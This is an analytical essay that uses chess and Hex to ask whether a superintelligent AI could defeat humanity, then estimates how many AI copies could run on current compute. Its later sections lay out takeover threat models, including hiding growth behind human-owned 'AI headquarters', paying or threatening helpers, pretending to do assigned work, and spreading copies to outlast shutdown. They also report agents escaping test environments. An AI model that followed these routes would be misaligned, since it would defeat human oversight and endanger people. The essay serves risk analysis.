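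Nobody has played enough games at a gap of 2,449 points to check the predicted odds. *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026) stresses that the Elo system assumes rather than proves that the true probabilities follow its formula. titotal calls the estimates crude for very large rating differences, and guesses that the real chance of beating Stockfish is much lower than the formula predicts, perhaps about the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program. The exact figure is therefore doubtful, but we can still be confident that the amateur will lose.

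### What the forecast needs

The forecast about Stockfish relies on the forecaster having evidence that Stockfish is better at this particular contest, and knowing that it aims to win and does not start from a lost position.

Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving to the airport depends on similar conditions. He takes for granted, for instance, that the friend can still get there in time. If the plane left an hour ago, the friend's skill makes no difference. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* compares the driver to a thermostat set to 20°C, since anyone can predict the room's temperature without predicting when the heating will switch on. That prediction also fails if the heater is too weak for the weather.

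A player's aim matters because skill can serve any purpose. A champion playing a small child may decide to lose, and anyone who predicted the winner from the champion's rating alone would be wrong.

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) shows why the starting position matters. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a perfect opponent cannot beat a careful player, who can always get at least a draw. The entry adds that this holds only while the opponent has to stay within the game. An AI that could pay a bystander to punch the other player would have options that the rules leave out.

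*What is Vingean uncertainty?*, an explainer on the website AISafety.info, notes that in principle a person who memorized every possible game of chess could be certain of not losing to Stockfish, if chess allows such a guarantee. Memorizing every game is feasible for noughts and crosses but not for chess. The explainer says any real conflict between AI and humans will probably be too complex for this kind of certainty.

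This is a good reason not to treat the conflict as a game of noughts and crosses, but it does not show that the AI could win. Chess is also a rich game, and no program can win it with only a king. People have tested cases between a lone king and a full set of pieces by playing with some pieces missing.

### A proof without a strategy

The board game Hex is a stronger example than chess of knowing who will win without knowing how, because mathematicians have proved who can win. Two players, Red and Blue, take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Each player owns two opposite sides of the board and wins by connecting them with an unbroken chain of stones. Stones never move once placed.

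The mathematician John Nash showed that the first player can always win. *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) sets out his proof, which goes like this:

1. Hex cannot end in a draw. Imagine a full board and take all the red stones connected to one of Red's sides. If they reach Red's other side, Red has won. If they don't, the blue stones along their edge form a chain between Blue's two sides.
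2. Hex is finite and involves no luck or hidden information. In any such game, either one player can force a win or both can force a draw. Draws are impossible in Hex, so one player must have a winning strategy.
3. Suppose that the second player has it.
4. The first player can then copy it. She places a stone anywhere, pretends it isn't there, and follows the second player's strategy with the colors and sides swapped. If the strategy tells her to play where the ignored stone already lies, she places a new stone anywhere and ignores that one instead.
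5. The extra stone cannot hurt her. *A Brief Review of Fixed Points, Hex Game and Hex Theorem* (2025) gives the reason: if the strategy needs that cell, she already has it, and if not, it makes no difference that she does.
6. So the first player would win as well. Both players cannot win, which means that the assumption in step 3 is false and the first player has the winning strategy.

The proof doesn't identify any good moves. Fabiano and Hayward (2020), in *New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune*, report that researchers know every winning opening move on boards up to 9×9, and four on the 10×10 board. Nobody knows an explicit winning strategy that works on boards of every size, or even a general rule for where to place the first stone. Even small boards are hard to analyze. Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza (2026), in *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards*, settled a 2004 conjecture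 by proving that the shortest winning chain the first player can guarantee on a 5×5 board has seven stones.

Hex therefore refutes any general rule that people may be certain of an outcome only if they can describe how it comes about. But the proof depends on all its assumptions, including a finite board. *Infinite Hex is a draw* (2022) shows that a game on an infinite board need not have a winner, so step 1 no longer holds and the first player no longer has a guaranteed win.

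The proof also applies only to perfect play. A novice who moves first against an expert has a winning strategy but will almost certainly lose because the novice cannot find it. This doesn't matter in noughts and crosses, where ordinary people can find the right moves. In a conflict with an AI, however, humanity might have a winning response, such as shutting down the right data centers early, and fail to find it or agree on it in time. A forecast therefore has to account for how the two sides would actually play.

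### A contest nobody has played

The condition about aims is easy to meet, because the dispute assumes that the AI is trying to defeat humanity. Without that assumption, we could predict from the Stockfish argument only that the AI would get what it wants, which might not require a conflict. Arbital suggests that people could recognize some of an unknown mind's intermediate aims. If they found an alien machine that efficiently collected and distributed energy, they could tell that someone had designed it for a purpose, even if they didn't know what the purpose was.

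Whether the AI's starting position is already lost depends on its resources. A program confined to one server may be closer to a lone king in chess, which cannot checkmate, while an AI that runs the factories clearly has a way to win. For an AI with some money and internet access, there is no proof either way. Nash's argument doesn't apply because it requires both players to have the same options, and here humans own the power stations while the AI can copy itself.

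People also know less about the world than about chess. They know every legal chess move, so they can be sure that a lone king never wins. In an example from Arbital, an 11th-century person shown a sketch of an air conditioner would not recognize it as a way to cool a house, because they would not know the physics that makes it work. A superintelligence might likewise win by using facts that people haven't discovered. This possibility makes it harder to be sure that the AI would lose, but it is not evidence that such facts exist or that the AI could use them with its limited resources.

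Evidence of superior skill is the hardest condition to meet. The forecast about Stockfish rests on thousands of recorded games. Similarly, a commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* says that nobody needs to know how Kasparov wins, because his record shows that he can. No AI has fought humanity, so there is no record from which to calculate a rating. Critics also question whether the claim that a superintelligence would win can be tested at all. Even if it can, the forecast has to rest on evidence from other contests.

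Defenders reply that skill shown across many fields is evidence of skill in a new one. People already make such judgments, often reasonably. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* expresses skepticism about claims that superintelligence would be all-powerful, but its author would bet their life savings on AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters working together on one move a day. The author expects AlphaZero to win 100 games before the humans win one, though nobody has held such a match. If people had watched an AI beat the best humans in business, diplomacy, scientific research and military exercises, they would be unwise to bet on the humans in another contest of planning, at least if both sides started equal.

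The strength of this reply depends on how closely the new contest resembles the old ones. The grandmasters' match would still be chess, with the usual pieces on both sides. In a conflict with humanity, the AI would start with far fewer resources, and its opponents could attack the machines it runs on. Success in research or business, where people supply the AI with computers and want it to succeed, would be weak evidence of how it would cope when they are trying to switch it off. Success in military exercises would be better evidence, especially if the AI regularly won from a weak starting position.

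An AI would not have to be good at everything to defeat humanity. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a chess position that Stockfish judges to be winning for White, although a person can easily see that it is a draw because White's extra pieces can't break through. Stockfish still beats every human, and the author infers that an AI could defeat humanity despite similar gaps in its abilities. That is possible, but people have seen Stockfish play enough games to know that this weakness rarely makes it lose. Without a comparable record for an AI, they could not tell whether its weakness affected only rare problems or a skill it constantly needed, such as avoiding detection.

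The chess comparison is a good answer to people who won't believe an AI would win until they hear the winning moves, but a poor one to people who doubt that intelligence brings enough power, because it assumes that the AI is the stronger player. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humanity to an amateur facing a grandmaster and argued that there is no point in discussing the details, since "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". titotal objects that the outcome depends on which pieces each side has. Stockfish earned its rating in games where both sides started with a full set, and a superintelligence with limited resources would start with far fewer pieces than its opponent.

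## How much skill can replace missing resources: handicap chess

titotal put the objection to the test by playing Stockfish with some of its pieces missing. Chess players have long evened out unequal games in this way, and call it giving odds. The results provide a rough exchange rate between skill and material, because they show how large an advantage in one makes up for a shortage of the other.

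### An amateur against Stockfish

In 2023 titotal, whose chess rating is about 1100, played Stockfish 14 at the strongest setting on the chess site Lichess. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won about 90% of the games. When it played without both bishops, titotal won about half. Without a rook, Stockfish won some 20 games in a row before titotal drew one, and titotal first won about 30 games later, a success rate of about 2%. When Stockfish was missing only a knight, titotal lost every game.

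titotal won by avoiding blunders and exchanging pieces whenever possible. Chess players traditionally count a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. A full set comes to 39 points, so Stockfish without its queen has 30, and the human has 30% more. If both sides then lose all their bishops and knights, the score is 27 to 18 and the human has 50% more. Stockfish also has fewer pieces left with which to set traps.

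The result with the rook looks odd, since on this count a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops. titotal explains that a rook starts the game shut in a corner and does little until late on. During the opening, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and had usually lost most of the lead before the extra rook could join in. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has since helped to run a large project on handicap chess, estimates what each piece is worth at the start of the game in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. His values fit titotal's results much better:

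| Missing from Stockfish | Traditional value | Kaufman's value at the start | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 | 8 | about 90% |
| Two bishops | 6 | 7 | about 50% |
| Rook | 5 | 4 | about 2% |

A resource therefore matters little until its owner can use it. If a conflict with an AI began before anyone had mobilized humanity's armies and factories, they might be as little help as the rook in the corner.

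The value of a handicap also depends on who receives it. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near international master level, the title below grandmaster. It is worth perhaps 600 points to a player rated 1800, and about 50 to an average eight-year-old, who loses pieces by mistake so often that one more makes little difference. Nobody knows where humanity would fall on this scale in a conflict with a superintelligence, because people have no experience of such a conflict.

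Robert Miles's reasoning about superior opponents implies that Stockfish should have won even without its queen, but it did not. titotal concludes that there is always some shortage of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome, and adds that a less intelligent AI under human control might beat a more intelligent one with far fewer resources.

### Engines that expect mistakes

Stockfish was a poor choice for testing how much skill can achieve from a bad position, because it chooses moves on the assumption that the opponent will always find the best reply. This works well when the sides are equal, but when Stockfish is missing its queen, it evaluates every move as losing and has no basis for preferring a trap that would catch most amateurs. titotal noticed this weakness and suggested that a human grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at rook odds (playing without a rook) by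 choosing positions an amateur would find difficult. Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, also points out that nobody had trained Stockfish for such games.

Volunteers have since adapted another program, Leela Chess Zero, which learned chess by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. The first of their two main changes was to train its neural network on handicap games. According to a developer in Kaufman's thread, the network always plays the side with missing pieces, against a second network that imitates human players. It learns how to play at a disadvantage and which replies people tend to miss. The volunteers have trained each network on 100,000 to 500,000 such games.

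The second change was to the search, the part of the program that looks ahead. Leela explores lines of play one at a time, and returns more often to moves that have turned out well for the side making them. The longer it searches, the more it concentrates on the opponent's best replies. This makes it play worse at a large handicap. Kaufman says that when the program searches deeper, it rates every move as hopeless and picks whichever would hold out longest against a perfect opponent. The operators therefore limited it to about 800 positions per move when it played without a queen.

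Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, found a way around this. For the opponent's moves, the program searches normally only until it has made a fixed number of visits, N. After that it stops revising its expectations, and selects each reply with a fixed probability:

probability of a reply = visits to that reply among the first N / N

Suppose N is 10, and the program has looked seven times at a natural-looking mistake and three times at the only good reply. A normal search would soon discover the mistake and spend nearly all its remaining visits on the good reply. Joshi's version goes on expecting the mistake 70% of the time, and uses the extra visits to work out how best to punish it. Joshi tested both versions without a queen against the same opponent:

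| Positions searched per move | Win rate, normal search | Win rate, Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

When it looked at 20,000 positions instead of 800, the program got worse with the normal search but kept improving with Joshi's. Joshi reports that the change added about 150 Elo points to the Leela bots' strength against people online.

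Great skill at ordinary chess evidently does not make a program good at winning with fewer pieces. The program also needs a realistic model of its opponent's mistakes. This weakens titotal's experiment as evidence about superintelligence, because an AI better than people at nearly everything would presumably be good at predicting their mistakes. It also makes an AI's success in equal contests weaker evidence about its chances in a very unequal one.

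### How far the exchange rate has moved

According to Joshi, before 2023 even the best engines could not consistently beat players rated over 2000 when starting a piece down. The Leela bots quickly changed this. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) compares two matches at knight odds from 2024. In March, grandmaster David Navara won six games, drew two and lost two against an early version without a specially trained network. In December, Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating, won one game, drew seven and lost six against a version with one.

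Both matches included blitz games, in which each player had three minutes plus two seconds per move. Navara scored 75% in his six blitz games and Liang scored 20% in his ten. By the Elo formula, this is a change of about 430 points in nine months, although 16 games are too few for a precise estimate.

The specialized network also did well when people had more time. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, reports an unofficial knight-odds match against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 15 minutes plus ten seconds per move. The network won 14 games, drew two and lost two. The best previous result by an engine was Komodo Dragon's three wins, eight draws and ten losses in three matches against grandmasters.

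Even the world's best players now lose blitz games at these odds. Fabiano Caruana, then second in the official world rankings, lost 8.5 to 0.5 at knight odds in January 2025. In May, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, lost 14 to 2. He won the first of 16 games, drew two and lost 13, including ten in a row (Kaufman 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). This was better than usual for someone of his standing, as players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 earlier games against the same version of the engine, without a win.

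With the bot missing a rook and the time control unchanged, Nakamura still lost 9.5 to 4.5, winning two of the 14 games (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). He had expected a larger handicap to make more of a difference.

In March 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project had its bot play without its queen against opponents missing one knight, a handicap that most players would regard as hopeless. The project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games within 16 hours. At three minutes per player, the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong opponents, so the organizers allowed an extra second per move. International masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games with the extra time. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating over 2700,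 won the prize, by 20 to 14. The next best, Felix Xie, lost 32 to 25, and nobody else came close.

In these results, skill made up for much more missing material than it did in titotal's games. There, an amateur rated 1100 could easily beat Stockfish when it lacked a queen. By late 2025, a person needed nearly the strength of an international master to break even with Leela at the same handicap in blitz. The improvement came from better training and search, so titotal's figures showed only how well one program did, not the limit of what skill could do.

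### What time is worth

Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer, doubts that such fast games prove anything, because players at this speed easily make blunders they would otherwise avoid (*Queen for Knight challenge*, 2026). Kaufman replied that he expects a bot to perform several hundred Elo points worse at long time limits. He thinks a strong grandmaster playing blitz is about as good as a player rated 2200 who has half an hour.

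The best comparison is between one grandmaster's results at two speeds. Joel Benjamin, a three-time US champion, played the knight-odds bot with ten minutes plus three seconds per move, and then played an eight-game match in January 2025 with an hour plus 30 seconds per move, about seven times as long. In a post two days before the match, Kaufman gives Benjamin's record in the faster games as one win, 14 draws and 62 losses, a score of 10%. Benjamin scored 56% in the match, with two wins, five draws and one loss, according to Kaufman's final tally, quoted by Blass (2025) in the same thread. Under the Elo formula, the difference between the two scores is about 420 points. This figure is rough because the match had only eight games, and the operators let the bot search more deeply after the first three, but it agrees with Kaufman's "several hundred".

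A larger test took place in Jerusalem on November 29, 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that 19 strong players played the bot at a chess club, with prize money for wins and draws and precautions against cheating. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, a normal time limit for serious tournaments. The bot moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. In 31 games at rook odds, against opponents with an average rating of 2166, it won 18, drew eight and lost five.

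The bot kept the positions so complicated that the players who lost eventually overlooked something, though most had made no obvious blunders. Every player who won scored at least 97% on Lichess's measure of move accuracy, while some lost with 90% or more. For decades, people had assumed that a master with an extra rook would beat any computer at this speed.

From these games, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even at rook odds with this much time, and about 2600 at knight odds. The rook-odds figure is fairly well supported, though 12 of the 17 people who played at those odds were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often better than their ratings. The knight-odds figure is less certain because the tournament included only two games at those odds. Benjamin, rated 2473, had narrowly won his match ten months earlier, but against a version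 of the engine without Joshi's search.

The same page puts the difference between blitz and tournament speed at about 600 points for rook odds, based on a comparison of the Jerusalem games with blitz games against members of the world's top 50. Some of that gap may come from the difference in opponents. Within the Jerusalem tournament, the bot's performance was about 100 points higher against titled players than against the whole field, partly because weaker players accepted early draws that stronger ones refused.

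If time matters this much, the pace of a conflict could matter as much as a large share of the resources. An AI that forced people to make important decisions within minutes would put them in the position of blitz players. People who could slow events down, for instance by disconnecting systems while they worked out what was happening, would make better use of their advantages. However, most of the Jerusalem players still lost even with the extra time they had at tournament speed.

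### Keeping the position simple

Before his match, Navara played through more than 250 of the bot's games and set himself five rules (Sadler 2024, *GM David Navara*): keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep positions simple and quiet, avoid lasting weaknesses, and watch the clock. His last loss came after he chose to cut his own time to three minutes plus one second per move. The winners in Jerusalem also simplified, reaching endgames where their extra material decided the result.

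The bots avoid even exchanges when they have less material. Kaufman explains that a player who is behind should do this against any opponent, because it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. Keeping more pieces also gives the stronger player more chances to find something that the weaker one has missed. Sadler notes exceptions where Leela gives up one of its own pieces to remove an active enemy piece and leave the rest cramped.

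In other contests too, people facing a cleverer opponent may do better to rely on simple measures whose effects they understand, such as cutting off power or payments, than to try to outwit it in negotiation. But an AI would have strong reasons to stop them, and even in chess, the side with more material can't always force exchanges. Nakamura knew he wanted them, but the bot often avoided them.

### Handicaps that remain too large

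With more time, people can still reliably beat a bot that starts with some of the larger handicaps. Benjamin scored 94% against the queen-odds bot with ten minutes plus three seconds per move. In games with one minute per player, the bot had won 338, drawn 50 and lost 58 against opponents rated above 3000 on Lichess's scale for such games. Kaufman says even the best players needed a second minute, or one extra second per move, to come out ahead.

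When the handicap is big enough, even a near-beginner can win. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post on LessWrong, had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess and had lost several times to the queen-odds bot. Against a version that started without its bishops and knights, the reader won after about nine attempts, in a game that took about 40 minutes. Once the bot had only a few pieces left, the reader could check each of its possible moves to make sure none did any harm.

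The same post suggests that online statistics make the bots look stronger than they are. People who keep winning tend to stop or move on to a harder setting, while those who lose keep trying. Many also copy the bot's fast pace and play worse than usual. The Jerusalem tournament avoided most of these problems, so it is better evidence than the million or so casual games.

A contributor to Whittington's thread observes that a player with good technique would always win with a queen for a knight, so the engine cannot draw unless the human makes a mistake. Skill therefore makes up for missing pieces only to the extent that the opponent plays imperfectly. Handicap chess doesn't show whether an AI with a few rented servers is missing the equivalent of a knight or of nearly all its pieces. titotal says an extra queen would be equivalent to having far more than 30% more people, since generals have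 often beaten much larger armies.

### What chess leaves out

Chess lacks several things that would help the cleverer side in a real conflict. A player can't recruit the opponent's pieces or invent a new kind of piece during the game. Both players see the whole board and know from the first move that they are playing. A commenter on titotal's post argues that an AI would have no reason to announce itself while it was weak, and that discovering its deception would itself be a test of intelligence. If people did not realize that a conflict had begun, they might never use their superior resources.

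Practice helps both sides in chess, but the sides in a real conflict might get little of it. Xiong had a losing record on his first day against the queen-for-knight bot, and Benjamin had played the bots hundreds of times before his match. Humanity might not get a second attempt after losing to a superintelligence. But the Leela networks also learned from hundreds of thousands of games with the same handicap against imitations of human players. An AI could rehearse a takeover only in simulation, and it might predict the responses of governments and armies much less accurately than a chess network predicts human moves.

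Chess also leaves out options that would help the less clever side, which in a real conflict would be humanity. A chess player cannot call in outside forces when the game goes badly, or attack the machine the opponent runs on. titotal points out that an AI discovered early might face all the world's armies while still depending on people for electricity and servers, and that it would be hard to "outthink a missile headed for your server farm".

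After the operators let the knight-odds bot search more deeply in January 2025, it lost only two of its next 1,700 or so games on the board. Kaufman leaves out three more that it lost on time because its computer had crashed or restarted. Excluding them makes sense for measuring how well the bot plays chess, but such losses would count in a conflict with people who control the power supply.

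## Many copies and growing resources

Anyone with enough computers can copy software, so an AI can add to its side much more easily than a chess player who starts without a queen and can replace it only by getting a pawn across the board. This is why Karnofsky, in his Cold Takes essay, thinks that AIs no cleverer than people could still defeat humanity if enough of them worked together.

Karnofsky's argument depends on the fact that developers train a model once, at enormous expense, and can then run it cheaply. He compares this to Windows, which cost Microsoft far more to develop than it costs to run on a home computer. Once training is over, the developer can use the same machines to run copies of the model.

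### Karnofsky's calculation

The figures come from researcher Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation a transformative AI would need. Karnofsky imagines that around 2036 a company builds the first AI that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. He measures computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

1. Training the AI takes 10^30 FLOP.
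2. Running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second.
3. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.
4. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this is about 300 million years.
5. The company could instead run 300 million copies for a year each.

That is over 1,000 times the number of employees at Intel or Google, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more machines and could research how to run AI more efficiently.

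The answer is sensitive to the second step. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth as much computation as Cotra's central estimate. Using her estimate for this step alone would cut the number of copies to about 30 million. He says using her central assumptions throughout would give more copies than his own figures do, because training would also take more computation.

A company might also have spent its whole budget on training. Karnofsky expects that if investors paid for training when success was uncertain, somebody would pay at least as much again once it had worked.

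### The same calculation with recent figures

The post *Counting AGIs* explains that the impact of human-level AI depends heavily on how many copies can run. If it is expensive to run, the world will hardly change at first, but 100 million copies as productive as typical American workers would be like nearly doubling the US workforce.

Companies rarely publish how much computation their models take to train and run, so an updated calculation has to combine estimates for different models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Its *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates that GPT-5 takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token to run. The calculation below assumes 300 billion.

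The next step is to decide how many tokens equal an hour of human work. Denain and colleagues start from a human thinking speed of about 380 words a minute, or 30,000 tokens an hour. At that rate, one copy needs 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP per second. They also use tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. If an hour of human work takes 300,000 tokens, each copy needs ten times as much computing power.

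| Training run | Tokens per hour of work | Copies it could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's AI of 2036 | not used | about 300 million |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 30,000 | about 6 million |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 300,000 | about 600,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 30,000 | about 1.3 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 300,000 | about 130,000 |

The last two rows use a figure from Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), who wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

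The new totals are much lower than Karnofsky's because the largest known training run used 2,000 times less computation than he assumed, while running a copy needs only 4 to 40 times less. The totals may still be too high, because they are based on chips working as efficiently when running a model as when training it. Denain and colleagues think that running a model uses only 5% to 30% of a chip's capacity. Recent models cannot do everything a remote worker can, so the table shows how many human-level AIs there would be if each needed as much computation to run as a recent model, though they might need more.

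AI companies own far more hardware than a single training run needs. Denain and colleagues estimate that in 2025 OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), enough for about 7 million digital workers. Their estimates range from 400,000 to 300 million, and they count only tasks that AI could already do. *Compute as People* gives a lower estimate, that one H100 does the work of two experts. At that rate, all the Nvidia chips in the world at the end of 2024 could have replaced about 8 million people, compared with roughly a billion human knowledge workers.

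Matching that billion would take 500 million H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If one company kept quadrupling its hardware each year from there, it would reach 500 million in about four years. If the cost of running a model of a given ability also fell ninefold each year, the low end of Epoch AI's range for recent declines, the same amount of work would be possible in under two years.

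Hardware may not keep growing this fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that the leading companies have grown faster than total chip production by taking a larger share of it, which cannot continue forever. Spending on AI hardware and buildings is already close to $1 trillion a year.

Copies could also think faster than people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. Together, they could do as much thinking as 50 million people, and each could react sooner than a person.

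### Growth from a small start

The copies in Karnofsky's calculation run on their developer's machines. An AI with a few rented servers would have to obtain computers for its copies, and it could do this gradually because each gain makes the next one easier. It could use money to rent computers, run more copies on them, and have those copies earn more money or win over more people. Human helpers can sign contracts and own property. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could pay or threaten helpers, or promise them good treatment after a takeover. The AIs could then use the helpers' property for what he calls an "AI headquarters", which would officially belong to people and so attract less suspicion.

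According to Denain and colleagues, a software engineer might charge $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging that GPT-5, if it can do the job, would do for $1 to $10. Suppose a copy of the AI costs $5 an hour to run and sells its work for $20. Each hour of work would then cover its own cost and pay for three more, so the AI could grow as quickly as it found customers and collected payment. But competition from other companies selling AI work would push the price down. At $6 an hour, a copy would have to work five hours to pay for one extra hour.

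If the number of copies doubles every T months, a group that starts with N copies has N × 2^(t/T) copies after t months. The table starts with 1,000 copies.

| Doubling time | Copies after 3 months | Copies after 6 months | Time to reach a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 8 million | 67 billion | 10 weeks |
| 1 month | 8,000 | 64,000 | 10 months |
| 6 months | 1,400 | 2,000 | 5 years |

If people discovered the group after six months, they would face 2,000 copies in the slowest case and 64,000 in the middle one. In the fastest case, growth would have stopped long before then, because the world doesn't have enough computers to run 67 billion copies.

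Whether people notice a group of copies may depend more on its size than on how long it has existed. Suppose they notice it at 100,000 copies, and it becomes too large to stop at 10 million. That growth takes between six and seven doublings. If the group doubles every week, people would have less than seven weeks to agree on a response and carry it out, but if it doubles every six months, they would have more than three years.

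Starting with fewer copies makes little difference in this model. Starting with 100 instead of 1,000 adds a delay of 3.3 doublings, which is just over three weeks in the fastest case. This is a strong argument for premise (3), that an AI could gain power from few resources, but only if the doubling time stays short. OpenAI took about six months to double its hardware, with support from investors and governments. A small group might double faster because it needs only a few more machines, but it would probably slow down as it grew or as people became suspicious.

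### What agents could do together in late 2026

Large groups of AI agents can already act against the same target. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A takeover would be harder because the copies would have to rely on one another's work for months without anyone supplying their computers.

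Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report.

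If limited capabilities are the main protection, that protection will weaken as the models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later with much more access to Anthropic's data, agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. It also found that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. During 2026, developers and testers also disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and entering other organizations' systems, including four in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

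According to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. Franzen worries more about people using AI to hurt each other. Cotra, whose earlier report supplied Karnofsky's figures, thinks nobody can confidently put a limit on the risk even a few months ahead. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that there is no settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that how quickly AI will improve once it does its own research is very uncertain.

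### Would other AIs defend humanity?

Critics of Karnofsky's argument expect a balance of power in which no single system can win, because many companies and governments will have powerful AI. He accepts that this is a reasonable answer to many horror stories about new military technology. But he replies that if AIs in general have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate against humans, it makes no difference how many companies own the AIs. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans.

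His reply works for an economy full of hostile AIs, but not for a single AI that starts with few resources. A group of 1,000 copies would face the millions of copies that OpenAI alone could run, which could search for intruders, repair software and watch for suspicious purchases. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, which suggests that defenders would have plenty of other hardware too. For the small group to win, the other AIs would have to join it, fail to notice it or be much less capable.

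Karnofsky thinks there is a reasonable chance that AIs would share goals, because developers use similar methods to build them. If the defending AIs run the same model as the attacker, they may share whatever flaw made it hostile. But even a small difference in goals could set two AIs against each other over who should control the future. Such a rivalry might give people more time, although a war between powerful AIs could still be disastrous for people.

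### Would the copies cooperate?

Copies of the same AI also might not cooperate, since they may have different instructions and information. Even loyal copies could make mistakes that the others fail to catch, which would be especially dangerous for a group in hiding. People who guard their systems with teams of AI agents would have the same problem.

Some evidence suggests that agents will cooperate even when no human planned it. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes OpenAI agents that used an old German-language wiki as a message board to collaborate on tasks. But they had been given those tasks, and cooperating on assigned tasks is much easier than keeping a conspiracy together for months.

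### Could rapid growth stay hidden?

A group of AI copies large enough to rival humanity would be easy to notice. If each H100 chip could run two AI workers, matching the world's knowledge workers would take 500 million chips, nearly 300 times as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Their owner would also need buildings and electricity for them.

A smaller group could hide more easily. The work of 20,000 people would take 10,000 chips, or 0.6% of OpenAI's hardware. Karnofsky suggests that to outsiders, such a group might look like a few people renting servers for a financial business. AIs inside a company might also pretend to be doing their assigned work. Ordinary growth in AI would make hiding easier too, because a few thousand extra chips attract little attention when companies are buying millions.

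More efficient software would let a group grow without buying hardware. Kaplan says better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user worries that Anthropic's low training figures undermine proposals to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters. The user's concern is that smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to build something dangerous. A reply points out that Anthropic's figure covers most of its models, so the most capable ones may have needed more.

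Hidden growth is therefore plausible up to a point, but the AI would have to become dangerous while still small. Karnofsky's argument from numbers is weaker here, because humans would far outnumber a hidden group of 20,000 human-level AIs. The group would need some other advantage, such as speed, better research or access to systems that people depend on.

### Switching the copies off

People own the computers that AIs would run on, and Karnofsky concedes that if the AIs' intentions became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. He expects the AIs to prepare for this by spreading copies over several sites, some hidden, and by gaining enough weapons and human allies to make governments hesitate, as they would before attacking a small country. The scale of the threat might also stay unclear until late.

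A single incomplete shutdown would only delay a group that could keep growing. If people destroyed 99% of the copies, the rest would need fewer than seven doublings to recover. To stop the group, people would have to remove copies faster than it added them. If the copies doubled every month, shutting down half of the total each month would keep the number steady. Shutting down 40% each month would still let the group grow by a fifth each month, while shutting down 60% would shrink it by a fifth.

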